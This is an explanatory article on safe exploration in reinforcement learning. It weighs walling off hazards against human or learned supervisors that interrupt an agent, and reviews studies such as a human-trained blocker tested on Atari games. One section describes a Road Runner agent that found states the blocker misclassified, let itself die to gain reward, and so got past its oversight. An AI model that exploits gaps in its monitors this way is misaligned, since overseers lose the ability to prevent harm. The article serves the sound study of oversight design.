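# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: removing hazards from the training environment or interrupting the learner

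## Exploration, danger and three ways to limit it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Some of those actions will be bad, and in a physical setting a bad action can injure a person or wreck a machine the first time the program tries it. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the program learn by trial without such accidents. Designers can remove the danger from the training environment, let the program encounter it in a simulator, or leave it in place and have a person or another program step in before harm occurs.

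### How an agent learns

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the agent observes the current *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, together with the next state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and it learns by changing the policy to get more reward. An agent's action affects the situations it will face later. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, whose answer has no effect on the next picture.

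For example, a robot might learn to carry boxes from warehouse shelves to a packing table. There is an open stairwell on one side of the floor, but the robot's program contains nothing about stairs. The state is the robot's position and whether it holds a box, and the actions are moves in four directions. The designers give it a reward of +10 for each delivery and −1 for every time step, so it receives less total reward for a delivery by a slower route.

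Researchers model a task like this as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, however the agent got there. The agent's objective is the expected value of its future rewards, with later ones discounted:

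r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the reward for a delivery or the penalty for an accident a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

The agent starts with no information about transitions or rewards and can get it only by acting. If it always repeated its best action so far, it might settle on a long route and never find the short one. So it has to *explore*, or take actions that do not look best on present evidence. Under a common simple rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the apparently best action otherwise.

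In the warehouse this rule is dangerous. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot's usual route runs along the stairwell, over squares where one of the four moves leads off the edge. On each such square the chance of a random move over the edge is 0.1 × ¼, or 2.5%. Over a hundred of these squares the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, about 92%. García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as blind to the risk of actions. More sophisticated methods do not necessarily help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, pointed out that an agent that coherently follows one exploratory plan for many steps could do more harm than one that moves at random.

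Amodei and colleagues described the aim of safe exploration as ensuring that exploratory actions have no negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. This definition permits some breakage if what the agent learns is worth it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) set a stricter standard. They called an action catastrophic if the human overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and distinguished such actions from merely poor ones, such as driving a car slowly. In this stricter sense, a *hazard* is a state or action in the training environment that can cause harm the designers will not accept even once.

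### Why a penalty comes too late

The natural first idea is to subtract a large number, say 1,000, whenever the robot falls. The trouble is one of timing, and a standard learning rule makes it visible. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get from taking action a in state s, and after every step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

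Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The penalty can enter only through r, which the robot receives only after it has gone over the edge. Until then, its estimate for driving off the edge stays at the initial value the designers chose, typically the same as for every other untried action. A penalty of a million would change how strongly the robot avoids the stairs after its first fall, but it couldn't prevent that fall.

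Saunders and colleagues wrote that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent (one that learns which actions earn reward without building a model of how the environment works) will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action or a similar one. For example, a robot that has fallen off a low kerb might avoid stairs, but someone would have to arrange the first fall and have some reason to think the lesson would carry over.

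The penalty does not reliably prevent later falls either. In cliff walking, a textbook exercise, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for stepping off a cliff. A Q-learning agent that explores with ε = 0.1 learns the shortest path, right along the edge, but still falls off occasionally because some of its moves are random. Constrained reinforcement learning, as OpenAI described it when releasing its Safety Gym test environments, raises the penalty until the agent keeps to an accident rate chosen by the designers. This method also needs accidents to occur so that it can measure their rate.

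A better algorithm cannot solve this problem if the agent learns only by acting. García and Fernández concluded that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot completely avoid undesirable states without some external knowledge, because it must visit such a state before it can label it undesirable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem hopeless for an agent without outside help, because its past observations don't tell it whether an untried action will be very good or disastrous. They also explain that theoretical work on reinforcement learning has mostly overlooked this difficulty because it typically assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the environment resets at the start of each episode (one run of the task from beginning to end). These assumptions are reasonable for a video game, but not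 for a robot that can be damaged by falling down a stairwell.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the fundamental obstacle as having to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, and groups earlier methods by the assumption each makes to overcome it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) distinguishes methods that give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe from methods that let it ask a mentor. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that, while the effects of actions remain uncertain, every interaction with the environment is a kind of exploration and may end in catastrophic failure.

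What prior knowledge can look like in detail is clearest in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026). The agent begins with a set of states that the designers assume to be safe. They also assume that a safety score changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The agent may then add a new state s to its set only if, for some state s′ already in the set,

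l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

where l(s′) is a cautious lower estimate of the score at s′ and h is the lowest acceptable score. An agent that keeps to this rule stays safe throughout, with a probability the designers can set in advance. For the warehouse robot it means creeping outward from a patch of floor that the designers know to be sound. The rule works if the score is something like the distance to the nearest drop, which shrinks gradually as the robot approaches. It would fail if the score were the height of the floor, which changes all at once at the edge.

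### Three approaches at one stairwell

Each way of limiting the danger brings outside knowledge into the learning process, and much depends on where the designers put it.

A robot's designers can wall off a stairwell before training starts. This is *hazard removal*, which means designing the training environment so that the agent cannot reach a hazard. The robot can then explore at random with no risk of falling down the stairs. But the designers have to know about the stairwell to wall it off, and the robot gets no experience of stairs.

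They can instead train the policy in a simulation of the warehouse, including the stairs, before loading it into a real machine. The stairwell is then a *simulated hazard*, which the agent can reach during training without harming anything real. The agent can learn from the penalty for falling, because even a thousand falls use only computing time. The simulated stairs must resemble the real ones closely enough for what the agent learns to apply to the real ones.

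The remaining option, *supervised interruption*, leaves the hazard reachable but has a person or program block, replace or halt the agent's actions before harm occurs. In the stairs example, the real stairs stay open and someone stands beside them with a remote control. OpenAI illustrates the choice between a barrier and a supervisor with a factory robot arm that may flail about at the start of its training. Its operators can put a barrier around it or shut it down whenever a person gets too close. OpenAI added that such simple physical measures will not always be possible for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions.

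Interruption takes several forms, which affect what the agent learns in different ways. The mildest replaces a single action. In the scheme that Saunders and colleagues tested on Atari video games, a human sees the current state and the agent's proposed action, and if the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe one to the environment instead. The agent also receives a penalty in place of the normal reward. The substitute is called a *fallback action*, and for the warehouse robot it would probably be braking. If there is no penalty and the supervisor never errs, this has almost the same effect as a wall, because a robot that tries to move over the edge stays where it was and loses one time step. The effects differ when the supervisor misses a case, adds a penalty or is no longer there.

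A supervisor can also end the episode and carry the robot back to its starting point. The agent then misses the rewards, positive or negative, from the rest of the episode, so the interruption changes its estimates even without a penalty. Whether they rise or fall depends on the reward scheme. At −1 per step, an untrained robot that wanders for 200 steps without making a delivery collects −200 before discounting, while one that heads for the stairs collects only −10 if the supervisor ends the episode after 10 steps. Designers who overlook this may train the robot to seek out the edge of the stairs.

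The bluntest form of interruption halts the whole training run. The engineers look at what went wrong, perhaps change the reward or the floor plan, and restart from a saved copy of the policy. If they discard the steps that led up to the halt, the agent has no data about the interruption and can't learn from it.

García and Fernández distinguish methods in which a teacher steps in without being asked from methods in which the learner requests advice, typically because it has low confidence in the current state. The teacher may be a human or a simple controller and does not need to be an expert in the task.

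### The options listed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues describe six general approaches to safe exploration. One gives more weight to rare disasters in the performance criteria the agent optimises. Another starts the agent from expert demonstrations, which reduces its need to explore. The other four concern where the agent explores and who oversees it.

Simulated exploration is the simulated-hazard approach. Amodei and colleagues thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in reality. Bounded exploration lets the agent explore freely inside a region where even its worst action is recoverable or limited in harm. For example, a quadcopter far above the ground can try many actions because a human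 or another policy will have time to rescue it. Bounded exploration is hazard removal if a fence marks the boundary, and interruption if a program turns the agent back there.

Trusted policy oversight requires a model of the environment and a policy that the designers already trust. The agent may explore only actions from which the trusted policy could recover. For example, a flying agent can dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy would pull out in time. Finally, human oversight has a person check potentially unsafe actions.

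Amodei and colleagues argued that human oversight is limited because an agent may need to take too many exploratory actions for a person to check, or take them too fast for a person to judge. Saunders and colleagues thought it infeasible for a human to watch an agent for 100 million time steps, which at one step per second would take more than three years without a break. Oversight would be practical only if the agent could reliably identify which actions are risky enough to refer to a person and had something safe to do while it waited. Waiting safely is harder for a helicopter in mid-air than for a warehouse robot, which can usually stand still.

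Engineers in 2016 often managed with hand-written exceptions, such as a routine that overrides a robot helicopter's policy whenever the helicopter flies too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. The same doubt applies to the wall around the stairwell, which doesn't protect against hazards the designers failed to foresee.

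### Safety in training and safety at deployment

*Deployment* is the use of the trained agent outside training, where hazards may be present and the supervisor absent. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning to cover constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", but other definitions cover only one of the two. For Saunders and colleagues, an agent is safe if it never takes a catastrophic action during training. *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines a policy as safe at deployment if, with exploration switched off, it selects safe actions in every state where unsafe ones exist. An agent can meet either definition and fail the other. The robot that trained behind a wall took no catastrophic action in training, but it may drive down the stairs of the next warehouse. A learner that wrecked forty robots on real stairs may have learned to avoid them reliably.

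Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that one could train an agent entirely in a controlled laboratory where no mistake is permanent. But they argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet novel situations in the real world, and that machine learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar environments.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, treats safe exploration, the absence of a supervisor and safe interruptibility as separate problems. An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not change the policy it finally learns. Success on one of these problems does not imply success on the others, so a comparison of wall, simulator and supervisor has to cover more than the number of accidents in training.

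Four questions matter when choosing a method. The first is how fast the robot learns its deliveries and how well it ends up doing them, since a wall or an overcautious supervisor may also keep it off useful routes. The second is how it behaves once the protection is removed. The third is how it responds to interruption, because a robot that loses reward whenever someone stops it might learn to avoid the supervisor instead of the stairs. The fourth is what the designers can guarantee. A sound wall holds whatever the robot learns, but the guarantee from a person with a remote control depends on that person's attention, and the guarantee from a simulator depends on how closely the simulator matches the real stairs.

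## The case for removing hazards from the training environment

Engineers have long preferred removing a hazard to guarding against it, and guarding against it to relying on someone to watch out for it. The case for hazard removal is that the same order should apply to a learning agent, whose mistakes are especially hard to predict.

### The engineers' ranking

The preferred measure is *inherently safe design*, which Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, describes as excluding potential hazards instead of enclosing or otherwise coping with them. Engineers who follow it would rather use a fireproof material than keep a flammable one cool, and would rather run a chemical reaction at low pressure than build a vessel strong enough for high pressure. Trevor Kletz brought the idea into the process industry in the 1970s with the motto "What you don't have, can't leak", which Ellis quotes in *Making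 Facilities Safer by Design*. Ellis contrasts this approach with "bolt-on" protection, which can and does fail.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) built the ranking into ISO 12100, its general standard for machine designers. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) is the first edition, and a revision is under way. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, gives 14 September 2026 as the end of public comment on a draft. In an earlier draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), designers must reduce risk in this order:

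1. Inherently safe design: change the machine, or the way people interact with it, so that the hazard disappears or the risk falls.
2. Safeguarding: add guards, which are physical barriers, or protective devices, such as a sensor that stops the machine when someone comes near.
3. Information for use: warn people about the remaining danger and tell them how to work safely.

ISO gives two reasons for this order. The first is that designers can eliminate a hazard only at the first step. The second is that measures inherent in the machine are likely to remain effective, whereas experience shows that even well-designed safeguards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. An earlier version of the standard gave the second reason in nearly the same words (ISO, 2003).

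Human supervision ranks low. In the 2010 edition, ISO lists it with training and protective equipment among the measures a machine's user can take. The recent draft requires designers to take into account that organisational measures such as supervision are less reliable than proven technical ones.

In the warehouse example, training the robot on a floor with no stairs corresponds to inherently safe design. A wall around the stairs is a guard, and a sensor that cuts the motors near the edge is a protective device. ISO's definition of inherently safe design excludes both, so they belong to the second step. The ranking alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a wall to automatic interruption, though it places both above a person with a remote control.

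The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) divides risk management more finely, into inherent, passive, active and procedural strategies. The wall is passive because it works without any device detecting the robot and responding. The sensor is active, and it gives no protection if it fails to detect the edge or the motors don't stop.

### Why the ranking might hold for a learning agent

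*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the safety-engineering literature and groups them as inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as building a bridge stronger than its expected load requires), safe fail (such as a fuse) and procedural safeguards (such as audits and training). *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) maps these four groups onto machine learning, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) develops the mapping further.

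Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as minimising both risk, which is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that may extend to the probabilities. Their example of inherently safe design is an airship without hydrogen, rather than one with hydrogen and a device to stop it igniting. In machine learning, they recommend using models that people can interpret and excluding input features that have no causal relation to the outcome. A model can't use a misleading pattern in a feature it never receives. They accept that these measures may reduce accuracy.

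These recommendations concern models and their inputs. Extending them to an agent's surroundings is a further step, and it needs support of its own.

One reason to remove hazards is that a supervisor may not have time to intervene. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider manual intervention suitable only for applications with sufficiently long time scales. When events take milliseconds, the only option left is something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. A wall works without anyone having to notice the danger in time. This matters more during training than in ordinary use, because an untrained agent attempts dangerous actions so often. If a supervisor catches 99.99% of them and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of at least one miss in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

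To interrupt an agent, a supervisor also needs a safe action for it to take instead. Amodei and colleagues, discussing how to define a passive agent, observed that suddenly stopping may not be passive at all for a robot carrying a heavy box. Designers don't need a fallback action for a hazard the robot can't reach.

A supervisor also costs more with every step the agent takes, while a wall is a one-time expense apart from maintenance, so it costs about the same over 100 million steps as over a hundred.

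The argument for removing hazards is especially strong for learning agents because their accident rates are hard to estimate. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from the record of similar valves, but a learning agent's accident record is a much poorer guide because its policy changes as it learns. A robot that kept to the middle of the floor last week may this week have found a short cut along the edge, near the stairs. If the training floor has no stairs, the designers don't need to know how often the robot would go near them.

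Finally, removing the hazard lets the agent explore freely. In their review *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) describe exploration and safety as conflicting, with a hard trade-off between them. This conflict disappears inside a boundary that contains no hazards. If the wall is sound, the warehouse robot's designers could set ε to 1 and the robot still wouldn't fall down the stairs. They could also use any learning algorithm, since the protection doesn't depend on the algorithm.

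### Barriers and limits

The most direct method is a physical barrier around the training area. People still have to go inside to repair the robot or put it back on its feet, so the door is a weak point. Machine designers solve this with what ISO calls an interlocking guard. The machine's hazardous functions can't run until the guard is closed, and opening it during operation triggers a command that brings the machine to a safe state. A training cage with such a door combines hazard removal with a simple form of interruption.

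A control system can also enforce a boundary through what ISO calls a limiting device, which prevents a machine from exceeding a designed limit on space, speed, pressure or load. The EU's machinery rules already require the instructions for autonomous mobile machinery to specify its intended travel, working areas and danger zones. Manufacturers could use the same specifications to set the boundary for training.

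Walking robots are difficult to train in the real world because they fall over and wander off, and someone has to carry them back. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that learned on real surfaces. It practised several tasks in the same training run, such as walking forwards and backwards. The system chose each task based on the robot's position, so that practice would tend to take it back towards the middle of its area. The learning algorithm also had a safety constraint to limit falls, and the robot had an automatic routine for getting up. Minitaur learned to walk on flat ground, a soft mattress and a doormat with crevices, with little human intervention. This shows that a bounded workspace can replace much of a supervisor's routine work. It is weaker evidence about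 preventing catastrophes, since the robot could survive its falls. Choosing tasks this way is also a less reliable boundary than a wall, because a robot that has not yet learned to walk backwards may not return when the system selects that task.

If designers can't keep the robot away from everything it might hit, they can make collisions less severe. ISO's draft includes limits on the force, mass or speed of moving parts as forms of inherently safe design. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 50 kg robot has 100 joules at 2 metres per second but only 6.25 joules at 0.5 metres per second. If 6.25 joules is harmless, a collision at that speed is no longer a hazard in the strict sense, and the robot can learn from it.

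### Removing actions

Designers can also leave the environment unchanged and remove the action that leads to harm. In the warehouse, they can delete "move towards the stairs" from the actions available on squares beside the edge.

For a policy that gives each action a probability, this takes two operations. The program sets the probability of every removed action to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to 1. If A(s) is the set of actions still allowed in state s, the new policy is

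π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s) for every a in A(s),

where the sum runs over the actions b in A(s). Suppose the robot would have moved forwards with probability 0.5, left with 0.2, back with 0.2 and over the edge with 0.1. After the removal, the first three probabilities become about 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22.

Q-learning must also leave the removed action out of its update, which uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Otherwise the update may use an estimate that the agent can never correct, because it can never try the action. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the robot has collected only its −1 per step. The estimates for the actions it has tried fall below 0, while the estimate for going over the edge stays at 0. The robot then overestimates the value of the squares beside the stairs and keeps returning to them. It still can't fall, but it learns its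 deliveries more slowly.

This method works only if the designers can write down in advance which actions to remove. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish explicit constraints, which a program can check numerically with a formula, from implicit constraints, which are too complex for an accurate formula and require a learned function. For example, "never exceed 0.5 metres per second" is explicit, while "never startle a forklift driver" is implicit. A program enforcing the second rule would have to assess each situation as it arose, much as a supervisor does.

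Designers can remove whole situations on the same principle. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should not carry a bucket of water into a room of delicate electronic equipment, whatever it plans to do with the water. They considered penalising the agent for gaining too much influence over its surroundings, but found problems with the available measures of influence. Locking the door would be enough to keep the robot out of this room.

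### Starting small and enlarging the safe region

With a fixed boundary, designers must decide at the start how much of the environment the agent may use. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that lets the agent expand the boundary as evidence accumulates.

SafeMDP works like the rule in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. The agent starts in a region the designers know is safe and adds a state only if a cautious lower estimate of its safety score meets a threshold. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby states have similar scores. As the agent moves, it takes noisy measurements of the score, and the model uses them to estimate the score of every state, including unvisited ones, with a margin of uncertainty.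 The agent then visits states whose measurement could help enlarge the region, and repeats the process until it can add no more.

Suppose the warehouse robot's score is its distance from the nearest drop, and the threshold is 0.5 metres. The robot measures 3.0 metres with a margin of 0.2, so its cautious estimate is 2.8. Moving one metre can bring it at most one metre closer to a drop, so it may add every point within 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 metres to its safe set. If it drives 2.3 metres straight towards the stairs and then measures 0.7 metres, its cautious estimate is 0.5 and it can go no further in that direction. Repeated measurements would shrink the margin and let the robot use some of the remaining 20 centimetres.

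SafeMDP also checks that the agent can get back from a state before entering it. A loading bay at the bottom of a steep ramp may be level and far from any drop, but a robot that can't climb the ramp would be stuck there. The algorithm excludes such states even when their safety score is good.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the agent explores all of the safely reachable part of the environment without violating the constraint. If a good storage area lies beyond a narrow strip that the agent can't cross safely, the agent will never use it. They demonstrated the method on digital terrain models, where a rover had to explore an unknown map, so no real vehicle was at risk. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites later methods in this line of work for optimising dynamical systems and for exploring non-linear ones with a guarantee.

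The hazard remains physically present throughout, and only a calculation that assumes gradual changes in safety keeps the agent away from it.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that designers may overlook a hazard. ISO accepts that designers can eliminate a hazard only after identifying it. Its draft requires them to search systematically for hazards in every phase of a machine's life, from transport to scrapping, though such a search may still miss some. ISO also warns against treating an absence of accidents as evidence of low risk.

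A better defence of hazard removal is that engineers can specify where the agent may go instead of listing what it must avoid. If they have inspected ten metres of floor and fenced it in, they don't need to know whether there is a stairwell, a chemical store or a busy road outside. This greatly reduces the number of hazards they can overlook, but some remain. For example, the robot might discover that it can pull a shelf down on itself. The fence wouldn't prevent this, but a person watching might recognise the danger without having thought of it before.

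The argument for removing hazards doesn't justify removing the supervisor. Hansson argues that engineers should keep later safety barriers even when calculations show them to be unnecessary, since the calculations may be wrong. His example is the *Titanic*, which could safely have four of its sixteen watertight compartments flooded. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez likewise regard a mechanism for human intervention as mandatory in every real-world application of reinforcement learning, though they don't think it makes an agent safe by itself.

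Another objection is that cautious designers will exclude too much, including states the agent needs to do its task well. In the warehouse, a fence three metres from the stairs might block the shortest route to the packing table. ISO recognises a related danger with ordinary machines, where people have an incentive to bypass a measure that slows production or prevents a task. Gradually enlarging the permitted area partly answers the objection, because the agent can regain some of the excluded space without anyone having to guess the right distance in advance.

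The objection that some hazards are part of the task is harder to answer. Kletz's motto suits a chemical plant, which can often make the same product with less of a dangerous substance. A self-driving car has to share the road with pedestrians, and removing them changes the task. Under ISO's ranking, designers may turn to safeguarding when eliminating a hazard isn't practicable. They can still reduce the danger at first by having the car drive slowly. At 5 km/h it has 1% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, and it can stop in a much shorter distance. But a car trained only at 5 km/h hasn't practised braking for a pedestrian at 50 km/h, and it will encounter pedestrians at that speed once it is in use.

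Removing hazards from the training environment is only partly analogous to inherently safe design in machines. ISO prefers such design because the protection is part of the machine and is likely to last as long as the machine does. A wall in a training hall stays behind when the robot leaves, and a language model trained without internet access loses that protection if it is deployed with a connection. A speed limit built into the motors goes with the robot, as does a limit on its available actions if the designers keep the restriction in the deployed program. ISO's preference therefore applies most fully to a robot arm that will work only in the cage where it trained. For a warehouse robot that will move to a building with open stairs, it supports the wall only as protection during training.

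## The case for a supervisor who can interrupt

If a supervisor replaces the wall, the warehouse robot can train from the start in the building where it will work, with the stairs left open. People already learn to drive this way, on public roads among pedestrians, with a licensed driver beside them who can take over. Saunders and colleagues point out that self-driving cars under development have the same safeguard, a human driver who takes control when they expect the system to perform badly.

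### What the supervisor doesn't need to know in advance

A supervisor only needs to recognise a danger when it appears, so nobody has to list the hazards or inspect the training environment beforehand. The supervisor can therefore enforce even constraints that nobody has stated, such as "never startle a forklift driver". This advantage belongs mainly to human supervisors, because a program can supervise only after someone has described the danger to it. Such programs include shields, which permit only actions that satisfy a formal safety rule, and safety filters, which replace actions that would lead to danger.

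The agent also trains on the real task, which for a self-driving car includes sharing the road with pedestrians. Saunders and colleagues doubted that simulation could replace this training, because people react to the agent and, for many tasks, nobody can simulate their reactions accurately. Safety also matters most in tasks that involve people.

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes a further benefit of training near the danger. An agent that has seen only good performances has no data on what to do when something starts to go wrong. Under supervision it can enter riskier situations, and the person's corrections become examples of how to get out of them. The warehouse robot would learn to back away from the stairs as well as to drive down the middle of the floor.

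Interruption works only if the supervisor can act in time. Saunders and colleagues distinguish *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which a change of course just beforehand can prevent, from those that are already inevitable by the time anyone can see them coming. In the video game Pong, a player can keep the paddle out of a forbidden zone by moving it away at the last moment, but the decisive error behind a lost point may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, in driving, a supervisor can brake for a pedestrian the car has failed to notice, but may be unable to do anything once the car has entered an icy bend too fast. Preventing that kind of accident requires a supervisor who understands the task well enough to step in while everything still looks normal.

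### Training a blocker

Since nobody can watch an agent for its whole training, Saunders and colleagues had a person supervise only the first few hours and then trained a program to take over. They tested the scheme on three Atari games. An agent can't do any real harm in these games, so the researchers chose one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe, and made sure that it was locally avoidable:

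- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which it usually does by touching the Coyote that chases it.

The procedure had three stages.

1. For about 4.5 hours, Saunders or Sastry watched an untrained agent play a slowed-down version of the game. The watcher replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The program stored every state and proposed action with a label recording whether the person had blocked it.
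2. With the game paused, the researchers used these labels to train a *blocker*, a classifier that imitates the person's decisions. It was a neural network that took in the screen image and the proposed action and produced a score. Any action whose score exceeded a threshold would be blocked. The researchers set this threshold low, because a needless block costs the agent a little time while a missed catastrophe defeats the purpose.
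3. The blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stayed in place permanently.

Without oversight, the agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the blocker overseeing it, the agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but this still fell short of the researchers' standard of no catastrophes.

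The Pong blocker also worked on new agents. Saunders and colleagues tried it on agents with different network designs, on one that used a different learning algorithm, and on one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every attempt to enter the zone, so one session of human labelling can protect many training runs. However, the forbidden zone in Pong is a fixed strip of the screen, and recognising a paddle near the bottom is much easier than recognising that a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

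### Why the blocker has to stay

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the blocker could be removed once an agent had learned from it. Their agents had a human supervisor at first, and were later penalized for catastrophes but no longer blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

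The researchers traced the problem in Pong to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it learned after it stops seeing examples of it. A network stores what it has learned about all situations in the same set of numbers. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it gets no new examples of what happens there. Training keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the rest of its play, which can gradually undo its aversion to the zone. Eventually the agent tries the zone again, receives the penalty, and relearns to avoid it. In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues use an existing name for this cycle, the "sisyphean curse" of reinforcement learning.

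Another possible explanation was that the Pong agent occasionally entered the zone by chance, because it chose its actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities in its policy. To separate the two causes, Saunders and colleagues left the blocker in place and counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe. They tested it with learning switched on and off, and with the agent either sampling from its policy or always taking its most probable action.

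| How the agent chooses | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, the rate of attempts was higher without randomness (about one in 13 episodes) than with it (one in 83), which suggests that bad luck was not the main cause. Switching off learning cut the rate to a quarter, and the attempts stopped only when the researchers removed the randomness as well. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability that its network assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

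This is good evidence that forgetting caused most of the attempts, though it comes from one game and one learning algorithm. The point at which designers switch off learning also matters. If they froze the policy while the probability of a catastrophic action stood at 0.3, the agent would presumably keep attempting it. The blocker couldn't forget what it had learned, because the researchers stopped training it before it took over.

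### How an agent got past the blocker

A fixed blocker can still be wrong from the start, and the agent may find its mistakes. This happened in Road Runner, where an agent that dies at the right moment on the first level repeats part of that level and can earn more points than it would on the harder second level. Reinforcement learning agents were already known to discover this trick, and a good blocker would have stopped it by preventing all deaths on the first level.

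With an early version of the blocker, the death rate was very low at first, but after 16 million frames of training it rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. When Saunders and colleagues watched the videos, they saw that the agent was dying in a new way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. This position looks different from others in the game, and they concluded that this was presumably why the blocker failed to stop the agent.

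They then checked the 20,000 frames of training data and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels. A blocker trained on the corrected data reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So the failure may have had two causes, an unfamiliar situation and errors by the human supervisors, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The sixteen million quiet frames are a worrying part of this result for anyone who wants to rely on a blocker. Researchers usually test a classifier on examples held out from its training data, which come from the same early period of play, but the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. If the agent can earn more reward by getting past the blocker, ordinary exploration becomes a search for situations that the blocker misclassifies, and each success makes the agent more likely to return to them. Saunders and colleagues suggest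 having a person supervise again periodically as the agent's behaviour shifts, to give the blocker new examples.

The danger is smaller in the warehouse because the robot gains nothing by falling down the stairs. It would be greater if the stairs led to a shortcut.

### The cost of the supervisor's time

A blocker saves a great deal of labour when it works. In their 2018 version, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, while the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level of play. Supervising all of them at that rate would have taken 500 hours. (The paper gives 125, which is the number of four-hour sessions.)

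How long the person must stay depends mainly on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic, because the blocker can't learn to recognise catastrophes without examples. Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula:

human time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The person's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

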